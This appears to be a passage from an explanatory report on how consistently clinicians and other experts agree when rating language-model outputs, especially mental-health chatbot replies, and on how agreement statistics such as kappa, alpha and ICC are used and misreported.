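D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested how much such close pairs help. They built several sets of pairs from the same 32,000 prompts to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the stronger GPT-4 Turbo as editor and judge. The figures below are the largest changes, in percentage points, on a benchmark of hard questions. Each comes from the best of 18 checkpoints in a training run, so the figures are somewhat inflated.

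| How the preferred answer arose | Fine-tuning on preferred answers | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo edited the model's answer | +0.65 | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo chose between two of the model's answers | +0.65 | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new answer | +2.45 | −5.00 | −1.70 |

Edited answers gave the best result, and completely new answers from the same strong model made results worse unless the developers used plain fine-tuning. New answers differ from the originals in many irrelevant ways, and a method that compares two answers learns those differences too. The edits were much less useful with DPO, though on a later version of the benchmark DPO gained about 5 points from both edits and choices. A clinic that collects edits should therefore test more than one training method. The editor was a language model told to improve clarity, correctness and engagement,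 and clinicians may edit less consistently.

Even an edit doesn't record how serious the fault was, but a critique can: "Could raise her blood pressure. Must not go out." Developers can use this information to weight the rejection more heavily, or to leave complaints about tone out of the training data. They can also turn the critique into an instruction in the prompt, or have a language model revise the reply and ask C to check the result. These steps take work, but without them a critique adds nothing to the rejection, because none of the losses above takes a reason as input.

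## Agreement measured among experts who review model outputs

Measured agreement among experts who judge the same model outputs ranges from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Some of the lowest figures come from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), in which three psychiatrists rated 360 responses on mental health.

The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, eating disorders and ADHD, varying how serious each problem was and how openly the user described it. Four language models answered every message. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rating scales and comparing practice ratings. Each then independently rated every response from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model wrote it.

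In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described three outlooks. One focused first on whether a response could hurt someone, another focused most on whether the user would stay in the conversation and seek help, and the third focused on whether the response took account of the user's culture and circumstances.

| Factor | ICC, one reviewer | Alpha | Mean score, safety-focused | Mean score, engagement-focused | Mean score, culture-focused |
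|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Seriousness of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
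| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Even the average of all three psychiatrists' ratings had an ICC of only 0.22 to 0.56, depending on the factor. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled rather than measurement error, and that neither averaging nor a larger panel can resolve it. Their numbers support part of this conclusion.

### How much of the disagreement is severity

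In this study, the further apart the psychiatrists' average scores were on a factor, the lower alpha was, with only correctness and actionability out of order.

A consistent difference in severity between reviewers can by itself push alpha below zero. Suppose two reviewers give every response a 4 and a third gives every response a 2. Two of the three pairs of reviewers disagree on every response, so observed disagreement is 2/3. Two scores drawn at random from the whole pool would differ only 4/9 of the time, because some draws take two scores from the same reviewer, and those always match. Alpha is therefore 1 − (2/3) / (4/9), or −0.50, although no reviewer scored any response above another. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha for boundaries to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low, but a consistent difference in severity can also produce a negative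 alpha.

The culture-focused psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses (92%) a 2 for boundaries. Scores like these barely distinguish one response from another, so they can't match anyone else's ranking. The paper also reports that this psychiatrist gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where the safety-focused one gave a 4. That is only slightly above the 92% for all responses, so it is weak evidence that the two directly opposed each other.

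The published averages and counts allow a rough estimate of how much differences in the psychiatrists' severity affect agreement on boundaries. The three averages imply a severity variance of about 0.82. The variance of each psychiatrist's scores around their own average is about 0.5 for the safety-focused psychiatrist and at least 0.2 for the culture-focused one. If the engagement-focused psychiatrist's scores varied about as much as the safety-focused one's, severity would account for roughly two thirds of the total variance. The consistency version of the ICC, which ignores severity, would then be about 0.25 instead of 0.087. That is still poor, so severity explains much, but not all, of the most extreme result.

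With a fixed cut-off, approval would depend almost entirely on how strictly the reviewer scores. If the developers counted a score of 3 or more for boundaries as approval, the safety-focused psychiatrist would approve all 360 responses and the culture-focused one would reject at least 332.

A narrow spread of scores also lowered the coefficients. The average scores for harm ranged from 3.94 to 4.78 out of 5, so most responses seemed fairly safe to everyone, and even mild disagreement would bring the ICC close to zero. Across all eight factors, the psychiatrists' scores were on average about half a point from the panel's mean. For comparison, scores of 4, 4 and 5 are on average 0.44 points from their mean.

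That distance was largest for responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts (both 0.60) and smallest for ADHD (0.46). Jafari and colleagues stress that the experts disagreed most where mistakes are most dangerous. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is only 0.14 points, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.26. Comparing categories from near opposite ends of a ranking of ten also makes a chance difference look more convincing than it is. Better evidence for their claim is that seven of the ten most disputed responses concerned suicide or self-harm, although such responses made up only a fifth of the sample.

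### Different outlooks or an unclear rubric

In the interviews, the psychiatrists' disagreement over boundaries seems to come from different principles. The culture-focused psychiatrist gave high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, because a model can't determine how isolated a user is or whom else they might ask. The safety-focused psychiatrist accepted any response that suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

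But the rubric probably contributed to the disagreement. It defined a 2 as a response that had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a 4 as one that stated its role clearly and recommended professional care when warranted. A response with no disclaimer that sensibly recommends seeing a doctor fits neither description. One psychiatrist seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer, and the other on the recommendation.

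If the form had asked, yes or no, whether the response says it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional care, the two psychiatrists might well have agreed on nearly every response. They would still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but that is a policy decision, which someone can make once instead of 360 times.

The culture-focused psychiatrist gave the highest scores on both harm factors, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as rating the responses more dangerous. In their published rubric, however, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If the scores followed that rubric, this psychiatrist was the strictest about empathy and boundaries but the most lenient about harm, and the engagement-focused psychiatrist, not the one who put safety first, was the strictest about harm. The psychiatrists may still have had coherent outlooks, but not quite the ones the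 paper describes.

The study also can't separate lasting opinions from error, because each psychiatrist rated every response only once. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents them from measuring how consistent each psychiatrist was. If the psychiatrists had rated 50 of the responses again a month later, similar scores would have suggested lasting opinions, and different scores would have suggested carelessness. Interviews can't replace that check, since people can find good reasons for a score they wouldn't give again.

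Three people are enough to show that well-qualified psychiatrists sometimes disagree this much even after a calibration session. The researchers call the result an existence proof and ask for replication. The study can't show how common each outlook is. If one psychiatrist in a random sample of three insists on an explicit disclaimer, the share of the profession who would do the same could be anything from about 1% to 91%. The researchers also chose these three for their different specialties and orientations, not at random, which makes disagreement more likely than on a panel from one department. With only one psychiatrist for each outlook, the study can't separate the effect of the outlook from that person's habits.

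### Higher agreement on suicide risk

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, found much higher agreement among clinicians on suicide risk, one of the subjects that had divided the psychiatrists most. They tested VERA-MH, a benchmark in which one language model plays a user who may be suicidal, a chatbot replies, and another model rates how safely the chatbot behaved. To check the judging model, they first needed to know whether clinicians agreed with one another.

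Six clinicians employed by Spring Health, a mental health company, judged 90 simulated conversations with three chatbots. A psychologist and two counsellors or family therapists judged each conversation independently, without knowing which chatbot it involved. They considered whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them, directed the user to human help, was supportive, and respected the limits of an AI. They rated each of these five dimensions as "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant".

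The three clinicians were unanimous on 336 of the 450 judgements, split two to one on 113, and all differed on one. Pairs of clinicians gave the same verdict 83% of the time. Their verdicts were spread across the four categories (34%, 31%, 24% and 12%), so two verdicts drawn at random would match 28% of the time. Alpha is therefore (0.83 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28), or 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.82.

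The researchers also calculated a running alpha, which was 0.81 after the first 30 conversations, 0.78 after 60 and 0.77 after all 90. These values are cumulative, so the second and third sets of 30 probably had an alpha of about 0.75 each. The clinicians rated a different chatbot in each set, so the small fall could be due to the chatbots as easily as to the clinicians.

The form might have inflated agreement. If a clinician found no sign of risk in a conversation, it automatically marked the other four dimensions "not relevant", so a single shared decision could count as five agreements. Bentley and colleagues recalculated agreement without those automatic verdicts, and also with the verdicts treated as ordered. The results stayed between 0.76 and 0.81.

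Overall agreement was high, but in 63 of the 229 disagreements between pairs of clinicians, one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". This was the most common kind of disagreement, because the worst fault a clinician marks determines the rating for the whole dimension. If only one clinician notices a missing crisis line, the two ratings can end up at opposite ends of the scale.

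### Why the two studies differ

The two studies report many coefficients, and their pooled alphas, 0.147 and 0.77, are the fairest to compare. Both combine all the dimensions, which tends to raise measured agreement because it also counts reviewers' agreement that chatbots do better on some dimensions than on others.

| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 360 single replies | 90 conversations of up to 20 turns |
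| Form | Eight scores from 1 to 5 | 30 items that determine one of four verdicts on five dimensions |
| A typical question | How serious is the harm that could follow? | Did the chatbot ask directly about suicidal thoughts? |
| Reply that never mentions being an AI | Reviewer decides how much it matters | "Suboptimal" by rule |
| Preparation | One 90-minute session | Training and calibration, then feedback after each set of 30 |
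| Reviewers | Chosen for different outlooks | Colleagues at one company |
| Identical verdicts, per pair | 34% | 83% |
| Pooled alpha | 0.147 | 0.77 |

The form seems to be the most important difference. The psychiatrists had to imagine who would read a response and predict what that person would do, and the engagement-focused psychiatrist pointed out that two reviewers might imagine different readers. The Spring Health clinicians mostly had to check whether something was in the text. When they rated whether the chatbot confirmed the risk, they chose "high potential for harm" more than half the time, nearly always because the chatbot had not established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. The rubric already specified how serious that omission was. It also specified whether a reply must say that it comes from an AI, a question that divided two of the psychiatrists.

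The rubric is also narrower. According to *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes the benchmark, it covers only safety, not whether a chatbot's help would be effective. Most of the psychiatrists' factors concerned quality, on which therapists of different schools have more reason to differ.

An earlier test of the same benchmark provides the best evidence that preparation and wording matter. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), at least three clinicians rated each conversation after limited training on the rubric. Their ratings matched only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the dimension, not much higher than the psychiatrists' 34%. The later study used more training, a revised scale and new conversations, so we can't tell which change helped most. But if most of the early disagreement had come from incompatible clinical philosophies, agreement probably wouldn't have risen to 83%.

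Alpha also depends on how verdicts are spread across the categories. If the Spring Health clinicians had still agreed 83% of the time, but 90% of all verdicts had been "best practice" and the rest "suboptimal", alpha would have been about 0.06. The study's alpha was 0.77 partly because its chatbots and simulated users produced plenty of failures.

Bentley and colleagues warn that the higher figure may be partly due to the reviewers working for the same company under the same risk guidelines, and that agreement might be lower without intensive training and feedback. High agreement also doesn't show that the rubric is right.

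### Facts, tone and the range of quality

In *Toward safer digital sexual health communication* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two specialists in skin and sexually transmitted diseases rated 180 answers from three language models on six qualities. The study used the same kind of five-point scale and the same version of the ICC as the psychiatrists' study. The specialists agreed on both facts and tone, with an ICC of 0.79 for accuracy, 0.89 for avoiding stigmatizing language and 0.95 for actionability.

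As expected, the specialists agreed slightly more often on accuracy than on stigmatizing language, giving identical scores 95% and 92% of the time. Accuracy had a lower intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) only because nearly all the answers were accurate, so its scores varied less.

Several features of the design made agreement easier. The rubric described every score and gave examples of stigmatizing and respectful phrases, so judging tone was partly a matter of looking for particular wording. For each question, the specialists also had reference points from the treatment guidelines of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Zhang and colleagues had excluded questions that required individual clinical judgement, where disagreement would have been most likely. The specialists practised on only three answers, so preparation can't explain their agreement. The five-point scale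 doesn't explain the psychiatrists' poor agreement either, since these specialists used one and agreed well.

Some judgements stay difficult even with detailed definitions. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, asked two annotators with clinical training to judge 60 replies to people who had described their troubles on Reddit. The annotators looked for nine behaviours, recorded whether each was present and, if so, rated its strength from 1 to 4. The researchers grouped these behaviours into three:

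| What the reply does | Weighted kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Soothes the writer | 0.80 | 0.58 to 0.90 |
| Reframes the situation | 0.69 | 0.39 to 0.85 |
| Endorses the writer's interpretation | 0.40 | 0.04 to 0.64 |

Suppose someone writes that her sister ruined her wedding on purpose. The reply "That sounds painful" soothes her, while "She clearly wanted to hurt you" endorses her view of her sister. "Anyone would feel betrayed" could count as either, because careful reviewers can disagree about what it implies about the sister.

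A narrow spread of endorsement levels is probably not the main reason for the low agreement on endorsement, because Chi and colleagues deliberately included replies with high and low levels. The intervals are wide and overlap, but 94 members of the public who rated the replies also agreed least on endorsement, with a single-reviewer ICC of 0.08, compared with 0.29 for soothing and 0.27 for reframing. A majority of them noticed only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both annotators had marked. The annotators therefore shared some ability that the public lacked, even though they often disagreed with each other.

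A simple count of majorities can be misleading. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts from a group of seven answered the same questions about each of 24 research papers on viruses and cancer, such as whether the sample was large enough. They were not reviewing model outputs, but the task was similar. At least two of the three chose the same answer on 310 of 336 multiple-choice questions (92%), yet alpha was 0.34. The researchers considered alpha too sensitive to a single differing answer and replaced it with their own measures.

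The 92% is weak evidence of agreement beyond chance. When reviewers can only approve or reject, at least two out of three always agree, so the figure would be 100% for any panel, even one that chose at random. With more options, all three reviewers can differ, but this is still uncommon. If each expert picked among three answers at random with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, at least two of them would match about 92% of the time.

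In the same study, all three experts gave the same answer to most of the questions, and only four of the 336 questions produced directly contradictory answers. The questions on which all three gave different answers were matters of judgement, such as whether the sample was adequate, whether the findings applied to African populations, and whether the evidence met certain criteria for establishing a cause of cancer. The study didn't measure how often experts agree on plain facts, because only one person extracted details such as publication dates.

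Grouping outputs can also remove nearly all the variation that agreement depends on. Gerhardinger, Straub and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, had eight clinicians rate answers to 15 common questions about emergency care. For completeness, empathy, clarity and length, each clinician gave one rating to all three models' answers together, on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Between 65% and 79% of the ratings were favourable, but the ICC ranged from −0.180 to 0.054.

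Rating three answers together averaged out the differences between them, leaving 15 items of similar quality. Clinicians also differ in what they mean by "I agree". These figures therefore don't show that emergency clinicians can't recognise a clear answer. A panel trying to improve a model would learn very little from such ratings, however favourable, because they don't identify which answers need work.

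These studies suggest that experts agree most when they check for something specific in the text, the rubric defines each score, and the outputs include clear successes and failures. Having a rubric that specifies what to look for seems to matter more than whether the subject is factual or emotional. This pattern rests on a few small studies that differ in many ways. A firmer test would be to give the same outputs to two similar panels, one with a detailed checklist and the other with a general scale.

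The outputs may affect agreement as much as the form does. The psychiatrists disagreed far more about the boundaries of GPT-5's responses than about those of the other models' responses, and Jafari and colleagues caution that reliability measured on one model may not hold for another. A clinic that switches models would need to measure its panel's agreement again.

### When experts set the standard for a benchmark

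Benchmark developers often treat expert verdicts as the correct answers and score a model by how well it matches them. In the VERA-MH study, GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians' majority verdict was 0.81, slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another. A majority verdict contains less individual error than one person's and is easier to match, so the higher figure doesn't show that GPT-4o is a better judge than a clinician. When the researchers treated GPT-4o as one more reviewer, overall alpha was 0.76, almost the same as without it.

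Chi and colleagues found a larger difference of this kind. Two language models agreed with the annotators' average endorsement score at 0.63 and 0.65, while the annotators agreed with each other at only 0.40. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of two reviewers with a reliability of 0.40 has a reliability of 0.57. If the annotators' errors were independent, even a perfect judge would correlate with that average at only about 0.76 (the square root of 0.57), so the models were close to the highest score possible with this panel.

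In the study of cancer papers, adding GPT-5's answers left the overall level of agreement unchanged, and the researchers concluded from this that GPT-5 matched the experts. A model can meet this standard more easily when the experts agree poorly with each other, a weakness that Calderon and colleagues warned of in their own test.

A judge with high overall agreement can still miss dangerous cases. Four language models found between 77% and 85% of the behaviours that most clinicians considered potentially very harmful. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* reports that an earlier version of the judge rated 88% of chatbot behaviour as best practice, compared with 46% for the clinicians. It never used the most serious rating, which the clinicians gave 7% of the time.

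A quarter of the human verdicts in the later study were not unanimous, so part of the judge's measured error is disagreement with a two-to-one vote. Developers could report a judge's accuracy separately for unanimous and split verdicts. Contradicting all three clinicians would be a clear fault, but a judge that contradicts a split verdict might only be agreeing with the outvoted clinician.

### Disagreement as error or as information

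Clearer rules, more training and majority votes can reduce disagreement within a panel. A panel should take these steps if the disagreement is error, but they remove information the developers need if it reflects real differences of opinion.

The VERA-MH results mostly favour the first view. Agreement was much higher after the rubric became more specific and the clinicians had more training. One psychologist and two counsellors or therapists reviewed each conversation. If all three had been equally likely to disagree with the other two, the psychologist would have been alone in about 38 of the 113 two-to-one splits, but this happened only 7 times. If the professions had held different philosophies, the psychologist should have been alone more often than chance. A likelier explanation is that the psychologists applied the rubric more accurately, although they may simply have known it better.

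Jafari and colleagues give three reasons why discussion couldn't settle the psychiatrists' disagreements. The psychiatrists had already done a calibration session, and a longer one might only have produced conformity. Their scores followed from different beliefs about what an AI should do. And there may be no correct answer in their field. One psychiatrist said, "There's no blood test for a good response." The paper also cites research on chatbot safety in which reviewers' demographic backgrounds predicted how they disagreed, a pattern that random error could not produce.

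The argument about conformity is strong because a team that discusses its disagreements every week may converge on the view of its most senior member, which would raise its alpha just as if everyone had become more accurate. The argument from beliefs is convincing for the missing disclaimer, where two psychiatrists stated clear and opposite standards, but much weaker for the other seven factors, because the study has no repeated ratings to show that the differences would last.

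Some disagreement comes from a lack of knowledge rather than from carelessness or different values. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance, and trials in which psychiatrists' agreement on diagnoses ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the disorder. Those clinicians could examine the patient, whereas a reviewer who estimates from one reply how likely an unknown user is to come to harm is largely guessing. A difference between two such guesses is weak evidence of either reviewer's values. Averaging the guesses is reasonable, but it would be better to ask reviewers about something they can see in the reply.

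Averaging ratings is harder to defend when reviewers really want different things. A strict rule on disclaimers may stop some people from relying too heavily on a chatbot, but drive away others who have nobody else to talk to. Jafari and colleagues point out that averaging a strict standard with a looser one is a policy choice that no psychiatrist on the panel made. They recommend asking reviewers to state their approach before they start, keeping each approach's ratings separate, and having people handle contested cases once the model is in use. On a panel of three, though, an approach may be only one person's habits, so developers should record each rating under the reviewer's name.

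A clinic can test, with little extra work, whether its reviewers disagree because of error or because they apply different standards. Suppose clinicians A and B approve 20 replies that C rejects. The clinic could mix those replies into a later batch without saying so, and ask all three for a one-line reason with each rejection. If C now approves half of them, many of the original disagreements were probably due to error. If C again rejects nearly all of them because they don't tell patients when to seek urgent care, the reviewers have different standards, and the clinic should choose one before the developers train a model on their decisions.

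## What surveys of published studies show about reporting

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 284 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used human judgements of longer machine-written texts. Only 46% reported any measure of agreement between reviewers. Among papers that stated the numbers, the median was three reviewers and 170 outputs. None used a power analysis, which calculates how many outputs a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

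Mei and colleagues gave papers credit for reporting any agreement statistic, whether or not it suited the study. Caban surveyed 55 papers from 2022 to 2026 on evaluating AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Caban chose the papers from nine categories, favouring prominent papers, and recorded which statistic each one used, how it assigned reviewers, what scale they used and whether the statistic suited that design.

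| What the paper reported | Papers |
|---|---|
| No agreement statistic | 26 |
| A chance-corrected coefficient that didn't fit the design | 11 |
| Raw agreement only | 5 |
| A suitable coefficient without a threshold or rationale | 2 |
| A suitable coefficient with both | 11 |

Caban's most prominent finding is that 26 papers (47%) report no chance-corrected statistic, but the count should be 31 (56%) because another five report only raw agreement. Some of these papers had no reviewer agreement to measure. Five of the 26 ran no rating study, and several others are benchmarks graded by a program, such as SWE-bench, which checks code by running tests.

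### How far to trust the 80%

Caban judged that 44 of the 55 papers (80%) had a mismatched, incomplete or absent statistic. Caban was the only human coder, but three language models from different companies also coded every paper. The four coders' figures for this share ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. They agreed well on which statistic a paper used (alpha of 0.83), but much less on whether it fitted the design (0.54). The second value is below the minimum of 0.67 that Caban recommends for exploratory work. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations the models gave as evidence did not appear in the papers.

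Caban warns that the sample was purposive, so the 80% figure does not estimate how common the problem is in the field. Caban also suspects that the choice of categories inflated the figure. But that choice could also have lowered it, because one category consisted of benchmarks that report formal agreement statistics, and that category supplied 9 of the 11 papers that passed.

Some of the coding rules are also debatable. Caban accepts Cohen's kappa only when the same two reviewers judge every output, and counts averaging the kappas of several pairs as a mismatch. But averaging pairwise kappas is an established practice, which Richard Light proposed in 1971, and it usually gives results similar to Fleiss's kappa when a fixed panel judges everything. For the clinic's panel of three, both methods give 0.58 if the lone verdicts are spread evenly among the clinicians. Caban's objection is stronger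 when reviewers rotate, because each pair may then share only a few outputs. The rule makes little difference to the total, because Caban faults two papers for averaging, and passing both would only reduce the 80% to 76%.

Most of the other mismatches are harder to defend. Four papers used an agreement coefficient to compare repeated runs of one model, which measures the model's consistency with itself. Five ignored the order of a graded scale.

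Researchers who use a suitable coefficient can still describe the result generously. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, another survey of reporting practice, Kunilovskaya and colleagues (2026) found an alpha of 0.585 among their own human coders and called it "decent". Caban objects that this description matches no stated convention, and by Krippendorff's standard the value is too low even for tentative conclusions.

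### Raw agreement in early work on human feedback

Studies have reported only raw agreement since the early papers on training models with human feedback. Caban cites OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, in which 40 contractors ranked model outputs and agreed 72% to 77% of the time, and says such figures can't be interpreted without knowing how often raters would agree by chance.

That seems too harsh for comparisons. If the InstructGPT figures count choices between two outputs in an arbitrary order, chance agreement is about 50%, and kappa would be roughly 0.44 to 0.54. The same percentages would be worrying for approvals and rejections. If a panel approves 90% of replies, chance agreement is 82%, so 77% agreement would be worse than chance.

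### Which human verdict a model is compared with

When a language model acts as the judge, researchers usually report how often it agrees with experts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. Raw agreement ranged from 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. These figures are hard to compare because "agreement with experts" can mean different things. In one study, the same judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51% of the time.

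That study was *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025). Four medical experts compared pairs of summaries and chose the first, the second or a tie. All four agreed on only 19.2% of the pairs on average, so two or three of the possible answers would usually match at least one expert. If all four experts judged every pair, a judge picking at random would match at least one of them between 60% and 87% of the time, depending on how often the experts used all three options. The model's 0.83 rate of matching at least one expert is therefore almost no evidence that it judged well. Its 0.51 rate of matching a clear majority is more informative, because random picks would do so only a third of the time.

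The fake judge that approves everything would also score well on the clinic's batch of 100 replies. It would match at least one clinician on 94 and the majority on 88, but it would also approve all six replies that every clinician rejected.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* recommends comparing the model's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with one another. This comparison at least shows how hard the task is.

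Even a raw agreement rate and a kappa together don't show how common each rating was. Li and colleagues cite a study with a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59, and attribute the gap to one rating being much more common than the rest. If both figures are right, chance agreement was about 0.51. That would mean one rating was dominant if reviewers had several to choose from, but that the answers were almost evenly divided if the rating was yes-or-no.

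### Kappas below −1

Some published agreement coefficients are impossible. In *Artificial intelligence as a surgical advisor before a DIEP breast reconstruction* (Tabrisi, Zdolsek and colleagues, 2026), eight plastic surgeons judged three chatbots' answers to 40 questions that patients ask before an operation. The paper reports a "Cohen's kappa" for all eight surgeons together, with values as low as −73.428.

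The lowest possible kappa is −1, which occurs when two reviewers never agree and each approves half the outputs. With eight reviewers, the minimum is much closer to zero, because eight people answering yes or no can't all disagree with one another. For Fleiss' kappa, the usual choice for a panel of this size, it is −1/7, or about −0.14.

The published averages allow a rough correction. For each chatbot, the tables give the average share of surgeons who chose its answer and how much that share varied between questions. If all eight surgeons answered every question, this is enough to estimate Fleiss' kappa across the 120 answers:

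| What the surgeons identified | Reported "kappa" | Estimated Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The most correct and easily understood answer | −73.428 | 0.19 |
| The least helpful or potentially problematic answer | −6.125 | 0.12 |
| Answers with inappropriate or incorrect information | −0.453 | 0.07 |
| The answer to include in a patient brochure | −22.342 | 0.19 |
| The answer at the lowest reading level | −0.199 | 0.36 |

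Agreement was low on most questions but better than chance on all of them. The surgeons agreed most about reading level, where they chose Gemini's answer 73% of the time, yet the reported kappa of −73 suggests that they disagreed more than chance would predict. Tabrisi and colleagues attribute the low values to personal preference and the subjective nature of the questions, which may explain some of the disagreement but can't explain that kappa.

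The abstract mentions none of this. It gives a kappa of 0.96 for the surgeons' 1-to-5 ratings of accuracy and describes agreement on the other qualities as weak. The 0.96 may be wrong too, since it comes from the same analysis. The researchers may have reported a different statistic as kappa. Cronbach's alpha and the ICC for averaged ratings can both fall far below −1. If the 0.96 is one of these, it measures the reliability of the eight surgeons' average rating, and the figure for a single surgeon would be about 0.76.

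### Cronbach's alpha and averaged ratings

Cronbach's alpha is a different measure from Krippendorff's alpha, although papers often write both as α. Psychologists use it to check whether the questions on a test measure the same thing. For *k* questions it is:

Cronbach's alpha = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the separate scores / variance of the total score)

Researchers sometimes calculate Cronbach's alpha with reviewers in place of a questionnaire's questions. Alpha then equals the consistency version of the ICC for the panel's average, so it isn't affected by differences in how strict reviewers are, and it rises as the panel grows even if individual reviewers agree no better. In the earlier example, where the ICC for one reviewer's absolute agreement was 0.50, a panel of five would have an alpha of 0.91.

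In *Exploring ChatGPT effectiveness in addressing direct patient queries on colorectal cancer screening* (2025), Maida, Mori and colleagues had five senior experts rate 40 answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and comprehensibility. The researchers report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.9, which they call "excellent internal consistency among expert ratings", and give no other measure of agreement between the experts.

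If the five experts took the place of the questions in the calculation, the 0.9 is the reliability of their combined score. By the Spearman–Brown formula, one expert's ratings would then have a reliability of about 0.64, and less if the experts differed in severity.

If the researchers treated accuracy, completeness and comprehensibility as the questions, the 0.9 instead means that answers with high scores on one of these qualities tended to have high scores on the others. It would not measure whether the experts agreed, because the same pattern would appear if each expert liked some answers and disliked others, even if no two experts liked the same ones.

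When an ICC describes averaged ratings, readers can similarly mistake it for one reviewer's reliability, but the notation can prevent this. *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), in which five experts rated analyses of financial reports, specifies ICC(2,1) for absolute agreement. The 2 means that the calculation treats the experts as a sample from a larger pool, and the 1 means that the result describes one expert's ratings. A *k* in place of the 1 would mean the panel's average. The study also reports Krippendorff's alpha for ranks, because some ratings were missing. The experts disagreed enough that the researchers decided not to treat any one person's scores as the truth.

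### What a report should state

To judge a reported agreement figure, a reader needs to know:

- who the reviewers were, how many of them judged each output, and whether they worked alone
- how many outputs they judged, and how the researchers chose them
- what the scale and instructions said, and how many outputs received each verdict
- how often the reviewers gave the same verdict, with separate figures for approvals and rejections if one is rare
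- which coefficient the researchers used, including any weights, the distance function or the version of the ICC, and its confidence interval
- how the researchers settled split verdicts, and whether they left out any outputs or reviewers
- if the figure describes a model judge, whether its verdicts had to match one expert, the majority or all of them

These details fit in one paragraph, as in the model passage that Mei and colleagues base on their own study. Such passages need checking, however. Theirs gives 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.54 on yes-or-no questions, while their methods section gives 81% and 0.51.

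The clinic could describe its panel of three like this: "Three of our clinicians independently approved or rejected the same 100 drafts, a random sample of one month's messages. They gave 262 approvals and 38 rejections. Pairs of clinicians gave the same verdict 91% of the time, with 95% agreement on approvals and 63% on rejections. Fleiss' kappa was 0.58 (95% interval 0.39 to 0.76). We settled the 14 split verdicts by majority vote and excluded no drafts."

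## How verdicts change over repeated rounds

The clinic's report describes its panel during a single batch. By the fifth round, clinicians A, B and C will have read hundreds more drafts and may have changed their minds about what a good reply needs. If their standard changes, the approval rate changes too, even if the model has not. A lasting change in a reviewer's standard is called drift. It differs from ordinary inconsistency, in which a reviewer judges the same reply differently on different days without adopting a new standard.

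### What a calibration session changes

In a calibration session, reviewers compare verdicts and agree on how to read the rubric. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) measured reviewer agreement before and after such a session. They use "cognitive atrophy" to mean a pattern in which a chatbot takes over a distressed person's coping and decisions instead of helping the person reflect. Three clinical experts wrote a rubric with 20 attributes, such as whether a reply is directive or assumes feelings the user never mentioned.

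Seven graduate students in clinical programmes applied the rubric to about 400 items, attended a workshop on their disagreements, and then judged about 400 new items. The three experts judged the same items, and their consensus served as the reference.

| Reviewer | Match with reference, round 1 | Round 2 | Change in points | Approximate 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | 82.8% | +1.6 | −3.7 to 6.9 |
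| 2 | 76.6% | 80.2% | +3.6 | −2.1 to 9.3 |
| 3 | 72.7% | 78.7% | +6.0 | −0.1 to 12.1 |
| 4 | 75.6% | 76.4% | +0.8 | −5.1 to 6.7 |
| 5 | 70.8% | 78.6% | +7.8 | 1.8 to 13.8 |
| 6 | 68.3% | 76.1% | +7.8 | 1.6 to 14.0 |
| 7 | 69.9% | 69.0% | −0.9 | −7.4 to 5.6 |

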